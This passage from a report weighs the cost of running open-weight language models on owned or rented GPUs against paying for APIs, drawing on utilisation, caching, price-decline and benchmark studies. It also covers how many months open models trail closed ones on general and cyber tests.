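Across the H100 tests, a token cost 17.5 to 36.3 times as much at one request per second as at full load. Mixtral 8x7B, which needs two GPUs, cost $15.25 per million output tokens at the lowest request rate, slightly more than the $15 Anthropic charged for Claude Sonnet 4.6, a far more capable model. At five requests per second, Mixtral's cost fell to $3.16.

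One request per second adds up to 66 million tokens a day, so the company with 50 million tokens a month would be well below the lowest rate Patil measured.

Full utilisation isn't realistic either, because requests queue. If 99% of users must get their first token within 0.3 seconds and later tokens at a steady pace, the Llama server can handle about 25 requests per second, and each token costs 18% more than the minimum. For Mixtral, the same requirement raises the cost per token by up to 91%. Overnight jobs can come closer to the minimum because no one is waiting for them.

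Buying extra GPUs for speed can also raise the cost per token. When Patil went from two A100s to four to run Mixtral, output rose by only a third, so each token cost about 50% more.

The largest model in these tests has 47 billion parameters, so the exact multipliers don't carry over to a model like K3, but any machine with a fixed cost is still more expensive per token when it produces fewer tokens. The tests also suggest that Pan and colleagues were too pessimistic about speed. Two A100s running Mixtral produced 2,347 tokens per second, almost three times the 800 that Pan and colleagues assume for 16 A100s running Kimi K2. Kimi K2 is much larger, but a well-configured machine could probably run it faster than they assume. The extra capacity would save money only if the owner had enough work to use it.

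### What API customers actually pay

List prices overstate what many customers pay for an API. With prompt caching, the provider stores intermediate results for text it has already processed and charges roughly a tenth of the normal input price when the customer resends that text. Agents benefit most because they resend the conversation at every step. Suppose an agent reads 19 tokens for each one it writes and 90% of its input is cached. At GPT-5's list prices, a million tokens would cost $1.69 without caching and about $0.73 with it, a tenth of the $7.08 that Pan and colleagues' formula gives.

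A self-hosted server can also cache repeated text, but this saves less than an API's caching discount. In Patil's tests, caching cut the cost per token by 20–22% at the highest load and made almost no difference at ten requests per second or fewer. An API customer gets the discount at any volume, but an owner has already paid for the GPU, so caching saves little when the server isn't busy.

Providers also sell batch processing at about half price to customers who can wait for their results, which weakens the argument for filling an owned machine with overnight work. The Kimi K2 machine broke even after 17 months at full load day and night, but this rises to 28 months if the API customer pays half price for everything outside office hours. Large customers can negotiate further discounts, which rarely become public.

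The choice of API affects the break-even time even more than the discounts do. Someone who is satisfied with an open-weight model can also pay a host to run it, often for much less than a closed model costs. According to Lenovo, DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens for R1, an open-weight model from early 2025. Even if every token in the Kimi K2 example cost that much, the machine would take 20 years to break even. Small models also take longer to break even against a cheaper API. A 32-billion-parameter model that breaks even in 2.3 months against GPT-5 needs about 14 months against GPT-5.4 nano, a small closed model that costs about $1.25 per million output tokens. It needs longer if input tokens are cheaper than output tokens.

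### Buying compared with renting

Lenovo's study compares the cost of owning its servers with the cost of renting from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. It spreads the purchase price over five years, assumes the machine is worth nothing afterwards, and includes maintenance, electricity, cooling and data-centre space, but not staff.

A server with eight H200s costs $398,000 to buy and $9.80 an hour to run, while Microsoft charges $114.66 an hour for an equivalent machine without a contract. Lenovo divides the purchase price by the difference in hourly cost and finds that buying breaks even after 3,793 hours, or 5.2 months of continuous use. Against Microsoft's cheapest rate, which requires a five-year commitment, breaking even takes 14.8 months. The study's abstract puts the break-even point at under four months and its summary puts it at six, so the calculation is a better guide than either.

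Lenovo calculates that a server with eight B200s has to run 5.3 hours a day over five years before buying it is cheaper than renting one by the hour. If the buyer replaces the server after three years, the threshold rises to 7.1 hours. An office that runs the server eight hours a day on 22 working days a month averages 5.8 hours a day, so buying is cheaper if it keeps the server for five years but not if it replaces it after three.

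Smaller cloud companies often charge much less than the three in the study. At half of Amazon's price, the five-year threshold doubles to 10.7 hours a day. On the other hand, Lenovo's assumption that a used server is worthless makes buying look more expensive than it is, especially during a hardware shortage.

The study also gives a rare public price for a machine that can run Kimi K3. Lenovo usually sells a server with eight B300s for about $786,000, well above the $400,000–600,000 that GPU prices and the XTX contract suggest. A buyer who needs only one server should probably budget for the higher price.

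Lenovo's comparison with APIs is less convincing. Lenovo calculates that this server can run DeepSeek R1 for $0.13 per million output tokens, one-seventeenth of DeepSeek's price. But that assumes the server sustains its benchmark speed of 70,000 tokens per second for five years. To match the API's price, it needs to average about 4,400 tokens per second, or 6% of the benchmark speed, which is still about 290,000 thousand-word answers a day. API customers also pay for input, so the real threshold is somewhat lower, but few organisations come near it.

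In Lenovo's own customer example, Onetera, which makes software for local governments, ran a 40-day pilot on a server with eight GPUs, and a single GPU handled all the traffic. Lenovo describes the other seven as room for growth, but they have already been paid for and will sit idle until traffic grows.

### How falling API prices affect a buyer

All of these calculations assume that API prices stay the same, but the price of a given level of ability has fallen quickly. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls 13-fold per year, based on the cheapest way to reach fixed scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions cost about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

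*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) found a slower fall of 5- to 10-fold per year between April 2024 and November 2025. Two studies of the wider market found even slower declines. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) put the fall in quality-adjusted prices at about 70% a year, and *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) put it at about 40%.

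A falling price limits how much a machine can ever save. If the price drops steadily, all the API bills it will ever replace add up to a fixed sum:

*Total future API bills = first month's bill × 12 ÷ natural logarithm of the yearly price factor*

For a 13-fold fall, the total is only 4.7 times the first month's bill. If an organisation spends $100,000 a month on an API and could move all of this work to one Lenovo server with eight B300s, it would pay $786,000 for the server plus about $12,000 a month to run it.

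| Estimate | Fall in API price | API bills the server could ever replace | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant price | None | No limit | 9 months |
| Zhu | 40% a year | $2.35 million | 12 months |
| Zhang and colleagues | 70% a year | $1 million | Never |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 5- to 10-fold a year | $520,000–750,000 | Never |
| Roodman and Bye | 13-fold a year | $470,000 | Never |

At the fastest rate, the API bill falls below the server's running costs after about ten months. From then on, the organisation would save money by switching off a server it has already paid for. The server's book value after the first year would still be $629,000 if it were written off evenly over five years, or $524,000 over three.

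The estimates differ partly because Roodman and Bye follow the cheapest model that reaches a given score, while Zhu averages list prices across the market and adjusts for quality. Zhu found that the price of any one model falls by only about 7% a year. Most of the decline comes from new models that offer more for a similar price. A customer who stays with the same model therefore gets almost none of it, and the server in the example would break even only about a week later than at constant prices. An organisation that regularly tests and switches to cheaper models could get much closer to the 13-fold fall.

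The fastest rate may also not continue for any particular task. Roodman and Bye found that prices fall 75-fold per year when a level of ability is new but only 4.7-fold two years later. The slower rate would still stop the server from breaking even. In Zhu's index, quality-adjusted prices didn't fall at all between January and July 2026. Zhu couldn't establish a decline in the quality-adjusted price of a completed task either, but the data are thin because the token counts come from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, which Zhu applied to all the earlier months. In a comment on Roodman and Bye's article, Nils H. Lehr asked how much of the fall comes from AI companies selling at a loss. If investors stop covering those losses, prices could rise again.

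Owners can benefit from better algorithms by loading a newer open-weight model onto the same machine. Gundlach and colleagues attribute about a threefold yearly fall in price to such algorithmic progress, and the rest of the decline to cheaper hardware and stronger competition. But if the amount of work is fixed, a more efficient model only leaves the machine idle for longer. The owner benefits financially if new work fills the spare capacity, which is plausible in an organisation whose use of AI is growing quickly.

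A newer model also has to fit on the buyer's existing hardware. Eight H200s can hold Kimi K2.6, but Kimi K3 needs 16. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best models rises 3- to 18-fold per year because the models are larger and reason for longer. A buyer who wants to keep up with the best open-weight models may have to replace or expand the hardware long before a five-year write-off ends.

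### When renting is cheapest

Renting suits work that comes in large bursts. Amazon charges $142.75 an hour for a machine with eight B300s. The machine has to produce about 18,000 tokens per second, or 26% of the benchmark speed, to be cheaper than the API at DeepSeek's old price for R1. Over five years, buying the server is cheaper than renting it if it is used for more than 5.8 hours a day. Renting is therefore the cheapest option when the machine runs at about a quarter of the benchmark speed or more, but for less than about six hours a day on average.

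For example, a company might need a model for only a week, to summarise a large archive. Buying a server for that would make no sense. Renting one for the week costs about $24,000. At half the benchmark speed, it would generate 21 billion tokens, for which the API would charge $46,000. If the API offered a half-price batch rate, the same tokens would cost $23,000, slightly less than renting.

Short rentals also protect the customer from falling prices, since they can stop paying when a cheaper option appears. A three-year commitment lowers Amazon's rate to $106.26 an hour, but the customer has to keep paying even after API prices drop, much like an owner. Renting in many short sessions adds to the cost, because the customer pays for the machine each time it loads the weights.

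Renting GPUs around the clock for a small amount of work is usually a poor choice. *From Hype to ROI* (Casoria, Araldo and colleagues, 2026) models security teams that use a language model to examine alerts about possible attacks. In its main example, 1,000 alerts arrive per day and 208 reach an analyst. The team has to rent enough GPUs to hold a complete copy of the model, however few alerts there are. At typical volumes, the rent exceeds the value of the analysts' time saved. The paper assumes that the server doesn't batch requests, which overstates the number of GPUs a busy team needs, but batching can't reduce that number below what one copy of the model requires.

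An organisation can also buy a server just large enough for its constant workload and send any work above that level to an API. The server then stays busy, and the organisation pays for the API only when demand exceeds the server's capacity.

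## Tests on real machines: speed, quality and cost per task

Tests on real machines measure how fast a model runs under load and how much of its work is correct, which makes it possible to compare the cost of a finished task. Cost models, by contrast, assume a machine's speed and treat every token as equally useful.

### Four setups and the same 64 programming tasks

*How many devs can you fit on a GPU?* (July 2026), by engineers at the Belgian research institute imec, compares four self-hosted setups with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, accessed through its API. Each was given 64 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of long software-engineering tasks, and automatic tests checked the resulting code. Every model worked through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The engineers varied the number of simultaneous agents and measured when the machines became too slow.

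| Machine | Model | Tasks solved | Sessions at a comfortable speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DGX Spark, a desktop machine | Qwen3.6 (35 billion parameters) | 37.1% | 1, and almost three times slower than Opus |
| One H200 | Qwen3.6 | 37.1% | 32 |
| Four H200s | DeepSeek V4-Flash | 41.9% | 32 |
| Eight B200s | GLM-5.2 | 63.3% | Fewer than 8; at 8, three times slower than Opus |
| Anthropic's API | Claude Opus 4.8 | 62.5% | Not applicable |

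GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8 did equally well on this test, differing by half a task on average. Opus solved 40 of the 64 tasks, while the two smaller models solved about 24 and 27. With so few tasks, the gap between the smaller models could easily be chance, but the gap between them and GLM-5.2 is too large to be chance. In this test, a team that wanted frontier quality needed the most expensive machine, which also served the fewest people.

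The DGX Spark costs about $5,200 (*Small Is Beautiful*, DSHR's Blog, 2026). It has 128 GB of memory, almost as much as an H200, so it can hold the same model. But the H200 produced at least 30 times as many tokens per second, and requests to the Spark began to time out with more than one or two users.

On the H200 machines, total output rose until 48 or 64 agents were working at once, then collapsed. imec attributes the collapse to competition for cache memory and to vLLM's default settings for dividing time between reading prompts and writing answers. GLM-5.2 reached its limit at about 16 sessions, which together produced only 175 tokens per second. One possible cause is speculative decoding, which speeds up answers for a few users but can slow the machine down for many. The engineers used published recipes without tuning them for this work, so the results show what a competent team gets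 at first. The hardware can probably do better, since the engineers expect that tuning can sometimes double what a machine handles.

### Why one machine must be busy 89% of the time and another only 15%

imec also calculated what the whole set of 64 tasks cost on each system. It spread the purchase price over five years and charged each run for the time it took: 28 minutes for Qwen3.6 on one H200, 31 for V4-Flash and 101 for GLM-5.2.

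| Model and machine | API | Buying, always busy | Buying, busy 30% of the time | Renting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6, one H200 | $57.67 | $0.43 | $1.43 | $1.62 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash, four H200s | $2.13 | $1.90 | $6.33 | $7.19 |
| GLM-5.2, eight B200s | $92 | $13.84 | $46.12 | $71.23 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $98 | – | – | – |

To break even with the API, a machine must be busy 89% of the time running V4-Flash ($1.90 ÷ $2.13) or 15% of the time running GLM-5.2 ($13.84 ÷ $92). Each percentage is the cost on an always-busy machine divided by the API price.

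The B200 server costs about seven times as much per run as the four H200s, but the API bill it replaces is 43 times as high. DeepSeek charges very little for cached input, and up to 98% of a coding agent's input can come from the cache. Alibaba offered no cached rate for Qwen3.6, so although it was the smallest model in the test, it cost 27 times as much through an API as V4-Flash. The two thresholds therefore depend at least as much on API prices as on the machines. If the price of GLM-5.2 halved, the B200 server would have to be busy 30% of the time to break even.

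The calculation leaves out electricity, maintenance and staff. Lenovo allows 12% of the purchase price per year for maintenance, which would add 60% over five years. That would raise the threshold for GLM-5.2 from 15% to 24% and the one for V4-Flash to 143%, which is impossible. imec cites average GPU utilisation of 15–22% for companies' internal developer tools, so a typical company would lose money even on the B200 server once maintenance is included.

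The costs also assume that each machine runs the number of sessions that uses it most efficiently, even if developers find it slow. V4-Flash produced 1,717 tokens per second with 64 sessions but 1,381 with 32, which is more comfortable for developers. At the lower speed, the run would cost roughly $2.36 even if the machine never stood idle, which is more than it costs through DeepSeek's API.

Counting only solved tasks changes the comparison a little. Opus cost $2.45 per solved task, GLM-5.2 on an owned server that was busy 30% of the time cost $1.14, and V4-Flash through DeepSeek's API cost 8 cents. Someone whose work V4-Flash can handle has no financial reason to buy hardware. DSHR's Blog argues that open-weight models are even cheaper in-house than through an API, and cites a test by Bloomberg and Vals AI in which building a small online shop cost $11.99 with Kimi K3 and $48.99 with Claude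 Fable 5. That test is good evidence that a customer can save money by switching models, but the V4-Flash result shows that moving the model in-house can cancel part of the saving.

### A larger bill at a lower price per token

Peng, Lin and Lee (2026), in *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents*, followed one developer at the Taiwanese electronics company Pegatron through two 28-day periods of ordinary work. In the first, the developer used Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and 4.8 through the API. In the second, the developer used Opencode, an open-source coding agent, with GLM-5.1 and later GLM-5.2. The GLM models ran in 4-bit versions on the company's own cluster, and the study priced them as four B200s at $16 an hour.

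| | Opus through the API | GLM, shared machine | GLM, reserved machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens processed | 15.3 billion | 906 million | 906 million |
| Price per million tokens | $0.57 | $2.83 | $11.87 |
| Bill for 28 days | $8,785 | $2,560 | $10,752 |

The API cost one-fifth as much per token as the shared machine, but its bill was more than three times as high because Opus processed 17 times as many tokens. Claude Code sent an average of about 480,000 tokens with each request, nearly all of them repeated from earlier requests. Anthropic read 99.3% of this input from its cache and charged a tenth of the normal price for it, which is why the API's average price per token was so low. Without caching, the same work would have cost $77,059. The two setups added similar amounts of code, about 76,000 lines with Opus and 80,000 with GLM, so the number of tokens is a poor measure of how much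 work either one did.

Low use also raised the owned machine's cost per token. If it had processed five times as many tokens in the same hours, its cost per token would have matched the API's price.

The $2,560 also depends on an accounting choice. The developer pays for 160 of the period's 672 hours, a normal working month, although the agents ran around the clock. Peng and colleagues call this a billing convention and give the fully reserved machine as the other extreme. Sharing saves money only if the developer's colleagues use and pay for the remaining hours.

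GLM's work needed more repair. In the GLM period, 74.9% of commits (saved changes to the code) fixed earlier faults, compared with 45.9% in the Opus period. The longest run of consecutive fixes rose from 18 commits with Opus to 58 with GLM. The total cost was $9,774 for Opus, $5,859 for GLM on a shared machine and $14,051 for GLM on a reserved one. The calculation included 15 minutes of a developer's time per fix at $35 an hour, and $893 for electricity and other running costs. The shared machine would stop being cheaper than Opus if the developer's time cost more than about $132 an hour, if the developer had to pay for more than about 405 hours on the machine, or if Anthropic gave a discount of about 45%.

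The study's only participant was its first author, who knew what it was testing. The model, its precision and the agent software all changed at once, so the model may not be the only cause of the extra repairs. Still, the result is a reason for caution about imec's finding that GLM-5.2 matched Opus. All of imec's models ran in Claude Code on separate tasks with a clear test at the end. Over a month in one large codebase, small mistakes can accumulate and one repair can make another necessary.

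### Where the tests and the cost models disagree

The tests and the cost models give similar results on renting versus buying. Based on imec's figures, buying eight B200s is cheaper than renting them once they are busy 19% of the time, or 4.7 hours a day. Lenovo, which included running costs, calculated 5.3 hours. Both tests also confirm that the result depends mainly on utilisation. Pegatron's reserved machine cost 4.2 times as much as the shared one for the same work.

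The sources disagree most about speed. Lenovo assumed 70,000 tokens per second for a server with eight B300s running DeepSeek R1. imec measured 175, 400 times less, on eight B200s running GLM-5.2, a model of similar size. Lenovo's figure comes from a benchmark at very high load, while imec's comes from a few agents with long prompts and untuned software. A buyer can expect to start much closer to imec's figure.

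imec's server was also 25 times slower than the 4,400 tokens per second that Lenovo's server would need to match DeepSeek's API price. It still beat its own API at 15% utilisation, because agents read far more than they write. At 175 tokens per second, the server would have written about a million tokens during the 101-minute run. Peng and colleagues list an API price of $4.40 per million output tokens for GLM-5.2, so the output accounts for less than $5 of the $92. The rest of the bill must be for input. A cost model that counts only output, as Lenovo's does, misses most of what the owner of a machine for coding agents would save.

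### Graphics cards and desktop computers

Small models are much easier to run. In *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs*, Knoop and Holtmann (2026) tested four models with 8 to 27 billion parameters on three Nvidia graphics cards that cost $500 to $2,000, trying 79 combinations of card, model, precision and workload in January. With an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model at 4 bits, an RTX 5090 produced 4,678 tokens per second for 64 users with short requests. When eight users each sent a document of about 8,000 tokens, output fell to 411 tokens per second. The first word of an answer appeared after 0.45 seconds, compared with almost ten seconds on the cheapest card.

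The paper's headline cost of $0.001–0.04 per million tokens, "40–200× cheaper than budget-tier cloud APIs", covers only electricity. Spreading the price of the card over two years adds $0.01–0.05, for a total of about $0.02–0.09. That is between 3 and 12 times cheaper than the $0.23 that Knoop and Holtmann calculate for GPT-5 nano, a small closed model. This advantage also depends on heavy use. An RTX 5090 pays for itself in 292 days at 30 million tokens a day, but takes 24 years at one million.

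The hardware costs far more than the power, so leaving it out matters. Yang and Armour (2026), in *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs*, compared four kinds of machine for models that need up to 96 GB of memory. For each kind, buying enough second-hand machines to match the speed of one professional graphics card cost $24,000–34,000, while a year of electricity for the accelerators cost $500–1,700.

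*Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) tested how much work such small models could take over. The study put about a million questions to more than 20 models with at most 20 billion active parameters. Half the questions were real ChatGPT prompts, and most of the rest were reasoning problems in subjects such as mathematics and physics. The study also measured power use on eight kinds of accelerator, from a Mac to data-centre chips.

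88.7% of the questions could be handled by at least one of the small models. To match that, a user would need all the models and a perfect way of choosing between them for each question. The best single model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, handled 71.3%. A ChatGPT prompt counted as handled if another language model judged the answer at least as good as that of Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model. This doesn't show that the answer matched the best closed model. The best small model handled 88.9% of these prompts but only 64.9% of the main set of reasoning problems.

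Saad-Falcon and colleagues define intelligence per watt as the share of correct answers divided by average power. GPT-OSS-120B on a Mac Studio scored 0.00418, which implies that the Mac's graphics processor drew about 170 watts. When both machines handled one question at a time, a B200 gave 1.6 to 2.3 times as many correct answers per unit of energy as the Mac. Processing questions in batches of 64 improved the B200's figure another 11 to 20 times. Running a given model locally is therefore less energy-efficient, mainly because a single user can't fill a batch.

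The energy savings come from using a smaller model. Saad-Falcon and colleagues simulated a day's traffic in which software sent easy questions to small models on Macs and hard ones to Qwen3-235B on H200s. If the software chose correctly 80% of the time, energy use fell by 64% compared with sending everything to the large model. Cost fell by 59%, but that figure is based on API prices for the small models and excludes the price of the Macs.

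These tests also measured how quantisation affects quality. Knoop and Holtmann found that going from 16 bits to 4 lowered the Qwen model's scores by about two percentage points and those of a 12-billion-parameter Google model by up to four. Yang and Armour found no measurable loss of quality at 8 bits across 28 pairs of models, and 27% lower energy use. A larger model at low precision can still be the better choice. In Saad-Falcon and colleagues' tests, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model at 4 bits scored 49.0% on graduate-level questions, just above a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model at 16 bits. None of these tests covers a model as large as K3 or precision below 4 bits.

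### Measured speed and the calculated ceiling

In late July 2026, a user on the Hugging Face page for Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 described running the model on two servers with eight H200s each. The user measured 103 GB on each chip, close to the 98 GB expected from an even split of the weights. The cache took 27 KB per token on each chip, matching the figure in SGLang's guide. The guide's cautious memory settings left room for about 309,000 tokens, or three conversations of 100,000 tokens each.

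The user measured 16.8 tokens per second, far below the calculated ceiling of about 350 for one user. That ceiling follows from the H200's read speed of 4.8 TB per second and the roughly 14 GB of weights each chip would have to read for each token.

| Model and machine | Ceiling for one user (tokens per second) | Measured | Share of ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3, 16 H200s | About 350 | 16.8 | 5% |
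| Kimi K3, 16 GB300s, without speculative decoding | About 580 | 118 | 20% |
| GLM-5.2, four B200s | 400–1,400 | About 185 | 13–46% |

The GB300 measurement comes from vLLM and the GLM-5.2 one from Peng and colleagues. The ceiling for GLM-5.2 is a range because it depends on how many of the 40 billion active parameters stay at 16 bits in the 4-bit version.

The user blames K3's low speed on the age of the chips. H200s can't calculate with 4-bit weights directly, so the software has to convert them first. That probably explains only part of the slowness. At 16.8 tokens per second, each token takes 60 milliseconds, of which reading the weights should take about three. If each of the 186 exchanges between chips for each token took 0.3 milliseconds across the two servers, communication would take 56 of the 60 milliseconds. The report doesn't measure the two causes separately.

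With 54 requests at once, total output rose to 147 tokens per second and was still climbing. The median request took 60 seconds, about twice as long as a request run alone. That delay might suit overnight work, but it would frustrate a team of programmers.

Long prompts and long answers also slow a machine down. A server running an agent spends much of its time processing input, and it generates little output during that time. Caches also grow as the text gets longer, which leaves room for fewer requests at once. In Yang and Armour's tests of four reasoning models, output speed fell to 19–46% of its initial level between the first 8,000 tokens of an answer and the last. The simple formula omits these effects, so it can reliably rule out a machine that is too slow but is a poor guide to how fast a suitable one will run.

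Depending on the software, a model can need more memory than calculated. The same user first tried K3 on vLLM, which loaded 130 GB onto each chip in a 16-chip setup and 127 GB onto each in a 32-chip setup. vLLM was apparently copying a large part of the model to every chip instead of dividing it, which left too little memory for the cache. SGLang worked after two fixes to its published settings.

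### What coding tests leave open

The two tests that measured the quality of large models on self-hosted machines, imec's and Pegatron's, both involved programming, which may suit open-weight models unusually well. When Saad-Falcon and colleagues sorted their questions by occupation, GPT-OSS-120B did best on computing and mathematics, averaging 86% across three sets of questions. It averaged 72% on questions for doctors and other health professionals and 64% on legal ones. The legal questions may have been harder, so this doesn't prove that open-weight models trail closed ones by more in law. But a hospital or law firm can't assume that GLM-5.2 would match Opus on its work just because it did on 64 programming tasks.

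Programming also has a built-in check, because an agent can run its code, read the error message and try again. A mistake in a contract summary produces no error message, so in other fields people would have to notice and fix more of the mistakes themselves.

Broader tests exist, but mostly for smaller models. Yang and Armour covered science, mathematics, general knowledge and tool use, but none of their 86 models had more than 400 billion parameters. Saad-Falcon and colleagues removed all non-English ChatGPT prompts and mainly tested single questions without follow-ups. There is little evidence on how frontier-scale models running on an organisation's own hardware perform with medical records, legal documents or less widely spoken languages.

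The number of users a machine can serve doesn't carry over either, as the tenfold difference between short requests and long documents on the RTX 5090 shows. Before buying, an organisation can test the model's quality on its own tasks through a host's API, using documents that aren't confidential, and then rent the machine to test its speed. Renting eight B200s costs about $1,000 a day at the rate in imec's calculation.

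## How long frontier abilities take to reach cheaper hardware

The server an organisation buys today will also run models released later. How good those models will be depends on the lag between a closed model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. Most estimates from 2026 put this lag at two to seven months for a buyer who can afford any machine, but it is closer to a year for someone with a single graphics card.

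### How to measure lag

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag as the number of days between its release and that of the first closed model to reach the same score. The scores come from the Progress Index, which the testing company Artificial Analysis uses to compare models from different years. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Moonshot posted the weights on November 4, 2026.

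The lag grows by a day every day and drops when a better open-weight model comes out. None had come out by December 3, so the lag had grown to 93 days. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind on that date, so an organisation that can't use Chinese models has to accept almost twice the lag.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, instead averages the lag over time. For every day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, it compared the best available open-weight model with past closed models, using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. The average lag was four months. Epoch AI's October 2025 estimate was three months, but it covered almost three years of releases, so the difference is weak evidence that the gap is widening.

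The four-month figure also rests on a lenient test of catching up. Scores on the index are uncertain by several points, so Epoch AI recalculated them many times from resampled data. It counted an open-weight model as level with a closed one if it came out ahead in at least 5% of recalculations. If the open-weight model's main score has to be higher, the lag rises to six months. The gap in points suggests a lag of about seven months, because the best open-weight models were on average 8 points behind and, according to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024.

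### Longer tasks, longer lags

The same model can be two months behind the frontier on one test and seven months behind on another. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a chart of 324 open-weight models, uses Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines about ten benchmarks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two of those models on cyberattacks in July 2026, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives much longer lags for one of them.

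| Test | DeepSeek V4-Pro (April 2026) | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index | 2.2 months | 3.4 months |
| 70 short cyber tasks | 5 months | 4 months |
| One long simulated attack | At least 7 months | Almost 7 months |

Each short task tests one skill, such as finding a flaw in a program. The long attack takes place in a simulated company network, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Small errors have more time to add up in a long task, as they did during Pegatron's month of programming. AISI treats the long attack as weaker evidence because it has few such tests. AISI also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it can't follow a long plan.

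Together, AISI's results put the cyber lag at four to seven months, down from the six to ten months it had measured for models released in 2025. Other estimates are similar. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) used a cyber version of the ECI, on which Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model. In a study reported by The Decoder, Lyptus Research measured how long a human would need for the hacking tasks that a model can do. Open models trailed by 5.7 months, which is also how long the best models have recently taken to double the length of the tasks they can do. An open model could therefore handle tasks about half as long as the best closed model could.

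A model that is only a few months behind can still be much less capable if closed models have just improved quickly. GLM-5.2 matched closed models from February 2026, but in April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2 to be significantly less capable than the strongest closed US models.

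Kimi K3 came within three points of Claude Fable 5 on the Intelligence Index (Cross, 2026, *Moonshot AI Kimi K3 Scores 57 on Intelligence Index*). But it did much worse than the top US models when AISI and CAISI tested its cyber abilities, including whether it could turn a known flaw into a working attack (NIST, 2026, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*). K3 scored 32.2% overall, while the top US models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

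That gap didn't last long. Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in August, and by late September Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, had found that it could build complete attacks on its own, as Mythos Preview had first done five months earlier. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but AISI has since published a similar finding about another model. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (AISI, 2026), published on December 8, reports that K3.1 Pro did about as well on three new simulated networks as Mythos 5, a closed model from June. K3.1 Pro's weights were released in November, so the lag was about five months, more than twice the 64 days Raschka gives for the same model.

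### What a single graphics card can run

Few people can spend $786,000 on a server. For everyone else, what matters is how long the best model their own machine can hold takes to match the frontier. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated this lag for Nvidia's RTX 5090, a gaming card that then cost under $2,500. With 4-bit weights and conversations of 8,000 tokens, the card can hold a model of about 40 billion parameters. Epoch AI compared the trend in the best models of that size with the trend in the best models of any kind.

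| Test | Average lag for one gaming card |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 7.3 months |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena (people choose the better of two answers) | 12.4 months |

The assumption of 8,000 tokens can be too low for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Epoch AI points out that they can average 20,000 tokens per answer. The cache would then take 15 GiB instead of 6.6, and the largest model that fits on the card would shrink to about 25 billion parameters.

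Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, which lists the group's findings through late October 2026, includes no newer estimate for a single card, but the group's May 2026 scores allow a rough one. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, released in February 2026, has 35 billion parameters, so it fits on the card. It scored 144.9 on the ECI. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, from late March 2025, scored 144.6, and OpenAI's o3, from mid-April 2025, scored 147. The lag was therefore ten to eleven months, towards the upper end of the 2025 range.

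This estimate could easily be off by several months. Epoch AI's uncertainty range for Qwen 3.5 Flash runs from 141 to 151 points, a spread equal to about nine months of frontier progress. The score comes from Alibaba's hosted version, and a 4-bit copy on a gaming card would probably score slightly lower.

Larger machines shorten the lag, but with diminishing returns:

| Hardware | Approximate price | Model | Lag when released |
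|---|---|---|---|
| One RTX 5090 | Under $2,500 in August 2025, without the computer | Qwen 3.5 Flash (February 2026) | 10–11 months |
| Eight H200s | $398,000 | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | 3.4 months |
| Eight B300s | $786,000 | Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 3.1 months |
| Eight B300s | $786,000 | Kimi K3.1 Pro (November 2026) | 2.1 months |

The H200 server costs more than 100 times as much as the card and cuts the lag by about seven months. Doubling that price cuts it by at most a few more weeks. The lags come from three different indexes, so the differences between the bottom three rows may not mean much. The indexes also measure general ability, and the lags are likely to be longer on every machine for long, unsupervised tasks.

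### Smaller models and larger ones

The model needed to reach a given level of ability keeps getting smaller, while the best open-weight models keep getting larger. The table below uses the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, which scored 142 on the ECI, as the fixed level of ability.

| Date | Model at least as good as DeepSeek-R1 | Weights at 4 bits | Leading large open-weight model | Weights at 4 bits |
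|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | – | – | DeepSeek V3 (671 billion parameters) | 360 GB |
| May 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion) | 360 GB | DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion) | 360 GB |
| July 2025 | Qwen3-235B (235 billion) | 125 GB | Kimi K2 (1 trillion) | 530 GB |
| February 2026 | Qwen 3.5 Flash (35 billion) | 19 GB | Kimi K2.5 (1 trillion) | 530 GB |
| July 2026 | 35 billion or fewer | 19 GB or less | Kimi K3 (2.8 trillion) | 1,560 GB |

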